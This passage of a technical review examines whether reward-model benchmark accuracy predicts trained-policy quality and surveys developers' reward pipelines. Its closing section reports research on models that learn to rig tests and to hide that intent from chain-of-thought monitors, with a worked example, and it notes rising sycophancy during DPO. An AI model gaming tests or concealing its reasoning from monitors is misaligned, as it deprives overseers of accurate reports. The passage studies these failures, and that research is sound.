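Best-of-Tails needs no graded answers, which makes it easier to apply than a cap or HedgeTune. But it is impossible to tell from the scores alone whether the answers in a heavy tail are right or wrong. In the PPE data, a simple measure of the spread of the top scores was no better than chance at predicting where a cap would help. That measure is cruder than the one in Best-of-Tails, which Gui and colleagues couldn't test because PPE lacks the normalised scores it requires.

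## Whether a reward model that tests better trains a better policy

Most developers can't afford to train a policy with every available reward model to find out which works best, so they usually choose one by its benchmark score. This only makes sense if reward models with higher scores produce better policies.

### What the benchmarks measure

Most reward model benchmarks measure accuracy on labelled comparisons. Each item has a prompt, a better answer and a worse one, and the reward model passes if it scores the better answer higher. Random guessing gives 50 percent accuracy. The most widely used benchmark of this kind is RewardBench, which Lambert and colleagues introduced in 2024.

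*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is harder than the original benchmark. Each item has one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25 percent. A reward model that picks the right answer in 80 percent of single comparisons would pass only 51 percent of these items if the three comparisons were independent. The prompts are also new, and about 70 percent are unpublished requests from real users. Reward models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original.

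One of the benchmark's six parts uses questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model's result on that part also depends on whether the gap between its scores for right and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among its scores for the right ones. The other five parts use only the order of the scores.

### Accuracy and best-of-n

Best-of-n also uses only the order of the reward model's scores, so accuracy should predict its results well. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for this method.

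Malik and colleagues tested whether imperfect reward models with higher benchmark scores also pick better answers. For each prompt in seven benchmarks, they sampled 16 answers from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model, and had each of 113 reward models pick the best one. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the average result of its picks was 0.87. Scores on the maths part of RewardBench 2 predicted results on maths and programming tasks especially well.

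The 113 reward models ranged from poor to excellent, which makes a high correlation easier to get. The correlation is less useful for choosing between two leading models. An average can also hide a failure on one kind of task, such as the code failures that Gui and colleagues found.

### Selection and training compared

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, compared best-of-n and PPO in one experiment. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model and flipped a different share of the training labels for each. Every reward model took a turn as the gold reward, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairings. For each pairing they computed

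$$\frac{J(\pi_{\mathrm{proxy}})-J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi_{\mathrm{gold}})-J(\pi_0)}$$

where $J$ is the average gold reward, $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, and the other two policies come from optimising the proxy and the gold reward with identical settings. If optimising the gold reward directly gains 2.0 and optimising the proxy gains 1.2, the ratio is 0.6.

The rank correlation between accuracy and this ratio was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO without a KL penalty. Proxies with similar accuracy could still produce quite different policies. The 90 pairings reuse the same ten reward models, so they provide less evidence than 90 independent pairings would.

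Wen and colleagues worked out how accuracy would relate to overoptimisation if the proxy were the gold reward plus independent noise, with both normally distributed. They solved the equations numerically, but there is a simple formula. At accuracy $a$, the gold reward rises by a fraction $\cos^2(\pi a)$ of any gain in proxy reward, where $\pi \approx 3.14$. This fraction is 21 percent at an accuracy of 0.65, 50 percent at 0.75 and 90 percent at 0.9. Under these assumptions, a developer could predict overoptimisation from accuracy alone.

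In these experiments, a reward model that tested better did not train a better policy. Under best-of-n sampling, the gold reward hardly fell when one of the ten models served as the gold model, but it fell for nearly every proxy when a different model took that role, even though some of the proxy-gold pairs had similar accuracy.

### Which comparisons make a better test

Accuracy was most informative for best-of-n when the better answer came from the middle of the gold ranking and the worse one from lower down, and for PPO when the test compared a top answer with a middling one. This fits PPO's stronger optimisation, which moves the policy towards answers near the top of the ranking. There, the reward model must distinguish good answers from very good ones.

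Testing the reward model on the same subject as the policy helped predict results for best-of-n but not for PPO. Accuracy on maths prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with best-of-n results on maths, while accuracy on chat prompts had a correlation of 0.29 with those same results. With PPO, the correlation between accuracy on maths prompts and results on maths was only 0.15. Wen and colleagues suggest that training on one kind of prompt affects behaviour on the others.

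The test was slightly more predictive with five answers per prompt than with two, but the differences were within the margin of error. The correlation rose from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO.

### Policies rated by people

These experiments used a model's score as a proxy for quality. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), by Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), used human judgements instead. It introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which includes both the graded answers that Gui and colleagues used and 16,038 comparisons by users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous models.

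One study used nine reward models to label preference pairs for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each reward model scored the same 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. The top-scoring answer became the chosen one, and the rejected one came from a randomly drawn rank that was the same for every reward model. The study then trained nine policies with DPO, put them on Chatbot Arena and collected 12,190 votes.

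In the table, accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the reward model scored the correct answer above the incorrect one, averaged over five subjects. Arena scores have a margin of error of about 10 points.

| Reward model that labelled the pairs | Accuracy | Arena score of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-70B | 69% | 1216 |
| Athene-8B | 62% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B | 60% | 1204 |
| OffsetBias-8B | 64% | 1200 |
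| ArmoRM-8B | 61% | 1189 |
| None (starting model) | – | 1178 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 61% | 1176 |
| Skywork-Gemma-27B | 56% | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B | 63% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-340B | 61% | 1172 |

On the usual Arena scale, the best policy would win about 55 percent of votes against the starting model. Four of the nine reward models, including the largest, produced no improvement. InternLM2-7B labelled the pairs for the third-best policy, even though it does worse than chance at ranking programs. Most of the training prompts came from Chatbot Arena, so this weakness may have mattered little.

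A reward model's accuracy on the human comparisons predicted the Arena scores better than its accuracy at telling right answers from wrong ones. Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 for their benchmark. With only nine reward models, the 95 percent confidence interval for that correlation runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. They also compared many measures on many subsets, which tends to inflate the highest correlation. A reward model's results on its weakest categories predicted the Arena scores better than its average did, perhaps because a policy can exploit a weakness in any category.

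The human comparisons also had an advantage as a test because they came from the same site as most of the training prompts and all of the final votes. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the Arena scores for writing style, the human comparisons became slightly less predictive, while the correctness tests remained as predictive as before.

RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the Arena scores. Frick and colleagues had picked popular models that already did well on RewardBench, so the models' scores on it differed only slightly. The negative correlation therefore does not mean that a low RewardBench score is desirable.

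### Another comparison of DPO labels

The same problem with RewardBench appears in newer results. In *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained STEP-GRM, a reward model that writes its own criteria and compares two answers on each before giving a verdict. They also compared the results of training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with DPO on pairs labelled by different reward models. Four of these reward models can be matched to benchmark scores. RM-Bench, the other benchmark here, tests whether a reward model prefers better content when the style varies. The last column averages one score on Arena-Hard and two on AlpacaEval.

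| Labels from | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Policy's average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | – | – | 40.3 |
| ArmoRM | 90.4 | 67.7 | 42.2 |
| RubricRM | 82.7 | 70.0 | 47.1 |
| STEP-GRM, 4 billion parameters | 85.3 | 74.0 | 46.9 |
| STEP-GRM, 8 billion parameters | 87.2 | 75.7 | 48.8 |

ArmoRM has the highest RewardBench score of the four reward models, but the policy trained with it performs worst. The RM-Bench ranking nearly matches the ranking of the trained policies, which suggests that a reward model used to label pairs should not be easily swayed by style. Four reward models are too few to establish this, though, and two of them are Chen and colleagues' own. Language models also judged the policies, so the win rates may partly reflect preferences that the judges share with the reward models.

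A general-purpose language model used as the judge did worse than any of these. Training on its labels gave an average of 37.7, below the starting model's.

### The reward model's lineage

Malik and colleagues used 17 of their reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks before training. Most of the reward models that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on RewardBench 2 raised that average to about 60, roughly what DPO achieved with the same preference data. RewardBench 2 could therefore identify poor reward models but not rank the decent ones.

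Some of the highest-scoring reward models did much worse than this. They were built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, while the policy came from the Tulu line. Both lines start from the same Llama 3.1 base model and differ only in their later training, so sharing a base model was not enough to prevent this. Results also dropped when the reward model was trained on prompts from a different collection than the PPO prompts. Changing the strength of the KL penalty didn't close the gap. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own policy instead of using the released reward model directly.

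Lineage doesn't always matter this much. It made little difference in Wang, Du and colleagues' gold-reward experiments, where the proxies had trained on answers from all the families involved. The important factor may be whether a reward model has trained on answers like the policy's. In Frick and colleagues' experiment, InternLM2-7B beat a Skywork reward model even though the Skywork model came from the same Llama line as the policy. That experiment used offline DPO, so the reward models never scored the new kinds of answer that a policy learns to write under PPO.

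### Accurate scores that are almost equal

Accuracy ignores how far apart the scores are, but the gaps matter in reinforcement learning. Razin and colleagues measure them by the reward variance, which is taken over the policy's own answers to a prompt:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi(x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi(x)}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)^2\Big]$$

The variance of the reward is half the average squared difference between the scores of two randomly sampled answers. If the policy usually writes answers with almost equal scores, the variance is low, even if the reward model ranks them correctly.

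Their main theorem gives a minimum training time. Suppose a developer wants the expected reward on some prompt to rise by $\gamma$, measured by either the proxy or the true reward. The time this takes is at least

$$c\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_0(x)}[r(x,y)]\big]\Big)^{-1/3}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy and $c$ depends on $\gamma$, the KL penalty, the maximum answer length and how sensitive the network is to its parameters. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum ten times longer.

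The reason is easiest to see in a policy with one adjustable number $\theta_y$ for each answer, from which a softmax gives the probabilities. Without a KL penalty, the gradient for that number is

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[r]}{\partial\theta_y}=\pi(y\mid x)\big(r(x,y)-\mathbb{E}[r]\big)$$

Training barely raises or lowers the probability of an answer that scores close to the average. The proof also shows that the higher derivatives are small when the variance in rewards is low, so the gradient can't grow quickly after a slow start.

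For a small example, suppose a policy writes a good answer half the time, a fair answer half the time and nonsense once in a million. Two reward models both use the range from −1 to 1:

| | Scores nearly equal | Scores far apart |
|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Fair answer | 0.98 | −1.00 |
| Nonsense | −1.00 | 0.00 |
| Pairs in the right order | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Reward variance | 0.0001 | 1 |
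| Gradient for the good answer | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| Time until the good answer reaches 75% | 122 | 1.2 |

Training with the more accurate reward model takes 100 times as long. The less accurate model's only mistake is that it scores nonsense above a fair answer, and the policy hardly ever writes nonsense. The theorem would guarantee only a 22-fold increase in the minimum time, because it has to hold for all policies and reward models.

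GRPO rescales each group's scores, so a good answer and a fair one would get advantages of $+1$ and $-1$ under either reward model. Razin and colleagues say their theory's implications also hold for GRPO in practice, but this example can't show why.

They also prove that for any starting policy, training with some perfectly accurate reward model is arbitrarily slow, while training with an almost wholly inaccurate one is fast. Two equally good starting policies can also need different reward models. Both proofs assume exact gradients and a policy with one adjustable number per answer. The proofs show that such cases exist, but not how common they are.

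### Reward variance in real training

Razin and colleagues then trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, with a policy-gradient method called RLOO and treated ArmoRM as the true reward. They built five reward models from different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers by other models. They made a sixth by shrinking the gaps between the true reward's scores without changing their order.

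| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% trained on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True order, smaller gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The reward model with perfect accuracy and low variance raised the true reward significantly more slowly than less accurate models did. In the first couple of passes through the data, training on a proxy raised the true reward more than training on the true reward itself, which had a variance of 0.256. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under a proxy and sometimes fell.

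These are the correlations across the six reward models after one pass:

| Property of the reward model | Gain in the reward used for training | Gain in the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on the policy's answers | −0.76 | −0.28 |
| Accuracy on other models' answers | −0.93 | −0.51 |
| Average of variance and accuracy | 0.68 | 0.94 |

The negative correlations for accuracy depend heavily on the artificial sixth model, and Razin and colleagues warn that accuracy isn't always a bad sign. Variance and accuracy on the policy's answers rank the five ordinary reward models in the same order, so those five can't show which property helped. The evidence for variance itself therefore comes from the sixth model and the theorem.

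The table shows that testing on other models' answers can mislead. Of the five reward models, the one that never trained on the policy's answers is the most accurate on other models' answers and the least accurate on the policy's own. Wen and colleagues found no consistent benefit from testing on the policy's own answers, but their reward models differed only in label noise, which probably lowered accuracy on both kinds of answer together.

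High variance doesn't help if the reward model is inaccurate, either. In a test of four public reward models on several policies, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance every time and produced the largest gain in its own score, but it was inaccurate and the true reward did not rise to match. The best reward model depended on the policy.

A better accuracy measure might count only the mistakes that harm training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) weights each wrong ranking by its expected harm to policy-gradient training. This weighted accuracy usually correlates more strongly with the trained policy's performance than plain accuracy does, but the correlation can still be weak.

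### Judges that reason before they answer

Reward variance does not directly affect DPO labelling, because the loss uses only which answer won. Even so, in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found that accurate judges of creative writing can still train poor policies through DPO. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to choose the better of two stories. Some judges wrote out their reasoning first, while others gave only the verdict. A 32-billion-parameter judge, trained on Reddit votes, supplied the labels and served as the gold evaluator.

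The reasoning judges were more accurate than the verdict-only judges at every size. Raychev and colleagues then used both kinds to label new pairs in online DPO, and gave the resulting policies Elo ratings based on the gold evaluator's comparisons. The gap below is the best rating reached with the verdict-only judge minus the best reached with the reasoning judge.

| Policy size | Judge size | Gap | 95 percent interval |
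|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 4 billion | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4 billion | 0.6 billion | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4 billion | 1.7 billion | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4 billion | 4 billion | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4 billion | 8 billion | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4 billion | 14 billion | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8 billion | 4 billion | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The less accurate, verdict-only judges trained the better policy in seven of the eight settings, and five of the intervals exclude zero. The intervals don't account for variation between repeated training runs.

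Reasoning may not be the cause, because the two groups of judges also differ in training method. Raychev and colleagues trained the verdict-only judges by supervised fine-tuning and the reasoning judges with GRPO. The gold evaluator is itself a verdict-only Qwen3 model, so it could favour policies trained with similar judges.

To check this, a different Qwen3 model compared 80 pairs of stories from two of the settings. It chose the story from the policy with the verdict-only judge in 42 cases (52.5 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 42 to 63), which is inconclusive. It chose that policy's story in 17 of 40 pairs with 4-billion-parameter judges and 25 of 40 with 14-billion-parameter judges. Gaps of 135 and 269 points would ordinarily mean win rates of about 68 and 82 percent, so much of the measured advantage may be specific to the gold evaluator.

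In one comparison that kept the training method the same, Raychev and colleagues saved a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge at several points in its training and used each version to train a policy. The version with 79.2 percent accuracy trained a better policy than the later one with 82.3 percent. This is a single ablation with the same gold evaluator, but it suggests that a judge's accuracy on a fixed test can keep rising after its newer versions stop producing better policies.

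Larger judges led to higher ratings. The best rating for a 4-billion-parameter policy rose from 1488 with a verdict-only judge of the same size to 1719 with a 14-billion-parameter one. But highly rated policies could still write repetitively. In one setting, 94 percent of the stories from the best verdict-only run had the same opening line.

*R-Align* (2026) compares two judges with similar benchmark accuracy, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, by using each to train the same Qwen3-8B policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy's scores on general, science, programming and instruction-following tests kept improving with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B.

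### Choosing for selection and for training

For best-of-n, a developer can reasonably choose a reward model by its test accuracy if the test uses the same kind of task and answers from the same policy. Checking the highest-scoring answers separately is still worthwhile.

A low test score is a good reason not to train with a reward model, but a high score is only weak evidence that it will train a good policy. Among reward models with decent test scores, the better candidates were trained on answers like the policy's own and can tell its best answers from its good ones. For policy-gradient methods that don't rescale the reward model's scores, the model also needs to give clearly different scores to the answers the policy usually writes. A reward model that isn't swayed by style seems useful for labelling DPO pairs, though the evidence is limited.

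None of these tests covers answers that the policy has not yet learned to give. A trial run covers them if it lasts as long as the planned training and an independent measure tracks quality throughout. In Raychev and colleagues' experiments, an 8-billion-parameter policy trained by a reasoning judge peaked at about step 130 of 460, so a trial of 100 steps would have ended before the decline.

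## What developers' reports and released models show

Most of the experiments so far used small models and a single kind of reward. Developers of large models combine several kinds, and some publish technical reports that describe how they do this and which uses of reward models they kept. But developers choose what to publish and seldom test one component at a time, so if a pipeline has no reward model, that is only weak evidence that one failed there.

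### From learned reward models to answer checkers

Meta built the training of Llama 3 (2024) around a reward model trained on human comparisons. In each of six rounds, Meta typically sampled 10 to 30 answers per prompt from the latest policy and fine-tuned on the one the reward model scored highest. It then ran DPO on the human comparisons themselves, with an added imitation term like that of Pang and colleagues. For reasoning tasks, Meta also trained outcome and step reward models, which it used to filter solutions with faulty steps out of the training data and to guide a tree search on harder problems.

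The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit that releases its training data and code, relied less on learned reward models. For Tülu 3 (2024), GPT-4o rated answers from several models, and Ai2 turned the ratings into DPO pairs. Ai2 then used reinforcement learning with rewards from answer checkers. Adding a reward model's score to the checker's reward made the results worse, but Ai2 still used a reward model to supply the initial weights for the network that PPO uses to predict a baseline. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), Ai2 used PPO for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models, but the 32-billion-parameter model needed no reward model because Ai2 trained it with GRPO, which has no such network.

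DeepSeek explained in its R1 paper (2025) why it gave up on process reward models (PRMs). General reasoning is hard to divide into clear steps, automatic step labels weren't good enough, and human labelling doesn't scale. A learned PRM is also prone to reward hacking, and retraining it takes extra compute and complicates the pipeline. DeepSeek still thought PRMs useful for reranking sampled answers and for guided search, but didn't think the benefits justified the added compute and complexity in large-scale reinforcement learning.

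DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone and used only fixed rules for its rewards, again for fear of reward hacking. For R1 itself, DeepSeek did use learned reward models for general requests. According to the later, expanded version of the paper, it used them only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking.

These reasons come from experience and aren't backed by measurements of how the abandoned PRMs performed. DeepSeek also cautions that its failures don't prove the approach can't work. Training with scores for reasoning has since been stable in PURE and PAPO, though on far smaller models.

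### Preference pairs in Olmo 3

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes a recent training pipeline in unusual detail. Ai2 trained Think models, which reason at length before answering, and Instruct models, which answer directly. Both kinds went through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning.

For Think, Ai2 made the DPO pairs without scoring any answers. Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen answer to each prompt, and the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. This method, called delta learning, requires only that the larger model's answers are usually better. Further fine-tuning on Qwen3-32B's answers had made the model worse, but training it to prefer them to the weaker model's answers improved it. In a single run with the 7-billion-parameter model, DPO raised the average on ten benchmarks from 70.1 to 72.7. Reinforcement learning alone raised it to 71.9, and the two together raised it to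 74.1.

For Instruct, Ai2 added pairs that GPT-4.1 had judged. Its first attempt, with a newer judge and newer models writing the answers, did no better than the old OLMo 2 data:

| Source of the DPO pairs | Average on nine benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Before DPO | 51.9 |
| OLMo 2 pairs | 55.5 |
| Newer judge and newer models | 55.4 |
| The same, always including answers from weak models | 56.3 |
| The same, with the worst answer as the rejected one | 57.4 |
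| Delta learning alone | 57.6 |
| Delta learning and judged pairs together | 60.4 |

Ai2's explanation is that the newer models were all too good, so the chosen and rejected answers hardly differed. This fits the poor results that Xiao and colleagues got from pairs with close scores. The gain here may not contradict their warning against using the very worst answer as the rejected one, because they were warning about the worst of up to 200 samples from one policy. Ai2's rejected answers came from a pool of different models, where the worst answer may more often be weak than broken.

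One benchmark, BigBenchHard, accounts for about two-thirds of the gain in average score from combining the two sources. Its score rose from 49.5 with delta learning alone to 66.9 with both.

More pairs didn't always help. Scores on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark, and ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, stopped improving at around 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, and adding more either made no difference or did harm. Scores on the AIME 2024 maths competition were still rising at that point. Ai2 therefore treated the number of pairs as a setting to tune. Rafailov and colleagues also measured declines when DPO continued for too long.

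### Reinforcement learning with mixed scorers

In the last stage, each kind of prompt has its own scorer. An answer checker grades maths, test cases check code, and a set of programs checks instructions such as a word limit. For chat, Qwen3-32B acts as a judge and scores each answer from 0 to 1, using a reference answer where one exists. Chat prompts make up about 20 percent of the training set for Think and 29 percent for Instruct. Every scorer gives one score to the whole response.

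Ai2 dropped the KL penalty, which many of the experiments in earlier sections relied on, and writes that this didn't cause overoptimisation. Fixed checkers are harder to exploit than a small proxy reward model, so the result is plausible for maths and code. The chat results are less reassuring. Ai2 later extended the reinforcement learning of its 32-billion-parameter Think model from 750 to 2,300 steps:

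| Benchmark | After DPO | 750 steps | 2,300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

The model's AlpacaEval chat score fell by 9.5 points while its results on tasks with fixed checkers improved. Repeated AlpacaEval runs have a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, so the fall is unlikely to be noise. Training with a language model judge's reward didn't prevent the drop, even though AlpacaEval also uses a language model as judge. Some of the decline may reflect a change of style that AlpacaEval's judge scores lower, and nobody reports a human comparison of the two versions.

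The chat prompts still seem to help. When Ai2 trained a 7-billion-parameter model on instruction-following alone, its instruction-following score rose but its score on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark, fell. With the full mix, the model followed instructions about as well and kept its chat score. The mixed run also got less training reward in each domain than runs on that domain alone, but did about as well or better on benchmarks. Ai2 suggests that mixing reduces reward hacking, but a mixed run also trains less on each domain, which would lower the reward even if hacking stayed the same.

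Ai2 acknowledges that reinforcement learning runs were too expensive for it to test every choice of data and algorithm. It tried new algorithms mainly on maths and reused the 7-billion-parameter model's data mix for the larger one.

### The policy as its own judge

DeepSeek has since dropped conventional reward models that output a single number. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes using rules or test cases where answers are easy to check. For other tasks, DeepSeek writes rubrics, and the policy itself judges the answers against them. Reinforcement learning trains the same network to answer and to judge, so its judging should improve along with its answers. DeepSeek says this gives robust scores and needs few human annotations, but its description of the method includes no comparison with a separate reward model.

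Such a comparison would matter because the judge and the policy share blind spots. If the policy has learned a false claim, it may both write the claim and accept it when acting as the judge. Rubrics aren't a reliable safeguard either. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training a 4-billion-parameter model with rubrics reduced the judged appropriateness of its answers to health questions from 54.1 to 26.0.

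Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, took a similar approach earlier with its Kimi K2 model. *Kimi K2* (Nain, 2025), a summary of the model's technical report, describes reinforcement learning that combines checkable rewards with a rubric reward from the model's own critique.

DeepSeek uses these scores to train separate specialists, for instance in maths and coding, and then merges them without any further reward. The merged model writes its own answers, and training pulls its next-token probabilities towards those of the specialists. With $w_i$ as the weight of specialist $\pi_{E_i}$, the loss is

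$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_i w_i\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{E_i}\big)$$

One way to estimate this is to give each sampled token the advantage $\ln(\pi_{E_i}/\pi_\theta)$. If the merged model gave a token a probability of 0.3, the advantage is $\ln 2=0.69$ when the specialist would have given it 0.6, and $-1.10$ when the specialist would have given it 0.1. DeepSeek found estimates from single tokens too noisy, so it compares the two models' probabilities over the whole vocabulary. The merged model gets feedback at every position, which is finer than a PRM's feedback, but it measures agreement with a specialist rather than whether a step is correct.

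Merging can't remove errors that the specialists learned from their scores. If a specialist were the best policy for its reward under a KL penalty, the earlier derivation implies that moving the merged model towards it would be the same as optimising that reward, including its flaws.

Training for Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 also ends with this kind of distillation. *Kimi K3*, a set of third-party research notes, lists supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning to train nine specialists, and distillation to merge them.

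Flaws can also pass from one company's model to another's. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how Thomson Reuters developed models for legal, tax and journalistic work from two finished Qwen models. The company used language models as judges during development, and reinforcement learning with rewards for faithful use of sources and accurate citation. It had no control over the data behind the original Qwen models, so the Thomson models start with whatever habits Qwen's own reward training produced.

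### The pipelines side by side

| Model | What scores the outputs | What the scores are for | Scores for steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (2024) | learned reward models | selecting and filtering training data, tree search | yes, in preparing reasoning data |
| Tülu 3 (2024) | GPT-4o, fixed checkers | DPO pairs, then reinforcement learning | no |
| OLMo 2 (2024–25) | language model as judge, fixed checkers | DPO pairs, then reinforcement learning | no |
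| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | fixed rules, learned reward models for general requests | reinforcement learning | tried and abandoned |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | checkable rewards, the model's own critique | reinforcement learning | none mentioned |
| Olmo 3 (2025) | GPT-4.1 for some pairs, fixed checkers, Qwen3-32B for chat | DPO pairs, then reinforcement learning | no |
| DeepSeek-V4 (2026) | fixed rules and tests, the policy itself with rubrics | reinforcement learning of specialists | none mentioned |

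For these models, fixed checkers now provide the reward wherever answers can be checked. Elsewhere, language models acting as judges have largely replaced reward models that output a single number. Developers usually score whole responses. The sample leans towards developers who release their weights. Companies with closed models publish long safety and capability evaluations but say little about the rewards they train on, so their practice may differ.

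### Habits that appear at the DPO stage

Researchers can check released models without relying on the developer's own account. Ai2 publishes a version of each model after every stage, and Wang, Du and colleagues compared these versions for Tülu 3 8B, OLMo 2 7B and Olmo 3 7B. They collected one answer to each of 1,000 prompts and used fixed rules to detect habits such as using headings and bullet points.

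Between supervised fine-tuning and DPO, the share of answers with such formatting rose by 24 percentage points in Tülu 3, 23 in OLMo 2 and 15 in Olmo 3. The share then stayed flat through the final stage. The length limit had cut off many of Olmo 3's answers, but more than tripling the limit changed the increases by less than one point.

Wang, Du and colleagues connect this with their controlled experiments, in which formatting raised a policy's proxy reward more than its gold reward. The connection is loose, because none of the three DPO stages used a conventional reward model. Language models judged the pairs for Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, and many of Olmo 3's pairs weren't judged at all. The judges may have scored formatted answers higher, or the stronger models that wrote the chosen answers may have used more formatting. Heading counts also don't show whether the headings made the answers worse.

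Wang, Du and colleagues describe the last stage as training on verifiable rewards without a reward model. This description omits Olmo 3's chat judge, a learned scorer that was part of the reward. Olmo 3's formatting stayed flat even with that scorer.

The pairs had a similar bias towards length. In about a fifth of both the judged and the delta-learning pairs for Olmo 3, before filtering, the chosen answer was more than 500 tokens longer than the rejected one. Ai2 removed chat pairs whose answers differed in length by more than 100 tokens. The models trained on the filtered pairs scored lower on maths benchmarks after DPO, but Ai2's staff preferred their shorter answers, and these models performed better after reinforcement learning.

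Sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users even when they are wrong, also appeared at this stage. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that Olmo 3 7B's rate of sycophancy more than doubled during DPO and stayed high through reinforcement learning. Training on the delta-learning pairs alone, which nobody had scored, gave a higher rate than training on the GPT-judged pairs alone, so a flawed scorer can't be the whole explanation. In the controlled reinforcement learning runs of Wang, Du and colleagues, by contrast, sycophancy hardly changed, and neither of their proxies gave it extra reward.

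### Why some developers don't grade the reasoning

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before its answer, and people or other models can check it for signs of misconduct, such as a plan to rig a test. Baker and colleagues (2025), whose work Wang, Du and colleagues cite, found that penalising such plans during training, by optimising against a monitor of the chain of thought, teaches models to hide their intent.

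Suppose a coding agent gets a reward of 1 for passing the tests and loses 1 if a monitor finds a plan to rig them in its reasoning. Rigging the tests then scores 0 if the reasoning mentions the plan and 1 if it doesn't. An honest solution also scores 1, but on a problem the agent can't solve honestly, rigging the tests without mentioning it gets the highest reward. The monitor therefore flags fewer plans as training continues, whether or not the agent cheats less.

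Some developers don't have graders score a model's reasoning. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in 2024, it wrote that it couldn't train the chain of thought to comply with policies or user preferences if it wanted to monitor the model's reasoning.

A PRM that scores the chain of thought during training is meant to catch mistakes, but a policy could raise its score by leaving out doubts and failed attempts without reasoning any better. The reasoning would then look cleaner and give a monitor less information. Dontsov and colleagues also found that PRMs are less reliable on chain-of-thought text, so a developer would risk losing that information for a weaker training signal.

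Scoring the steps of the final written solution avoids most of this pressure. Using a PRM only to choose among finished answers does too, because it doesn't change the model's weights. But fine-tuning on the chosen answers brings the pressure back if the training text includes the reasoning that led to them.

Developers can also shape a model's reasoning without grading its content. DeepSeek used different length penalties to train V4's reasoning modes, and the DPO pairs for Olmo 3 Think include the chains of thought of both Qwen models. Both methods change the text that a monitor would read, though neither specifically targets admissions of misconduct.
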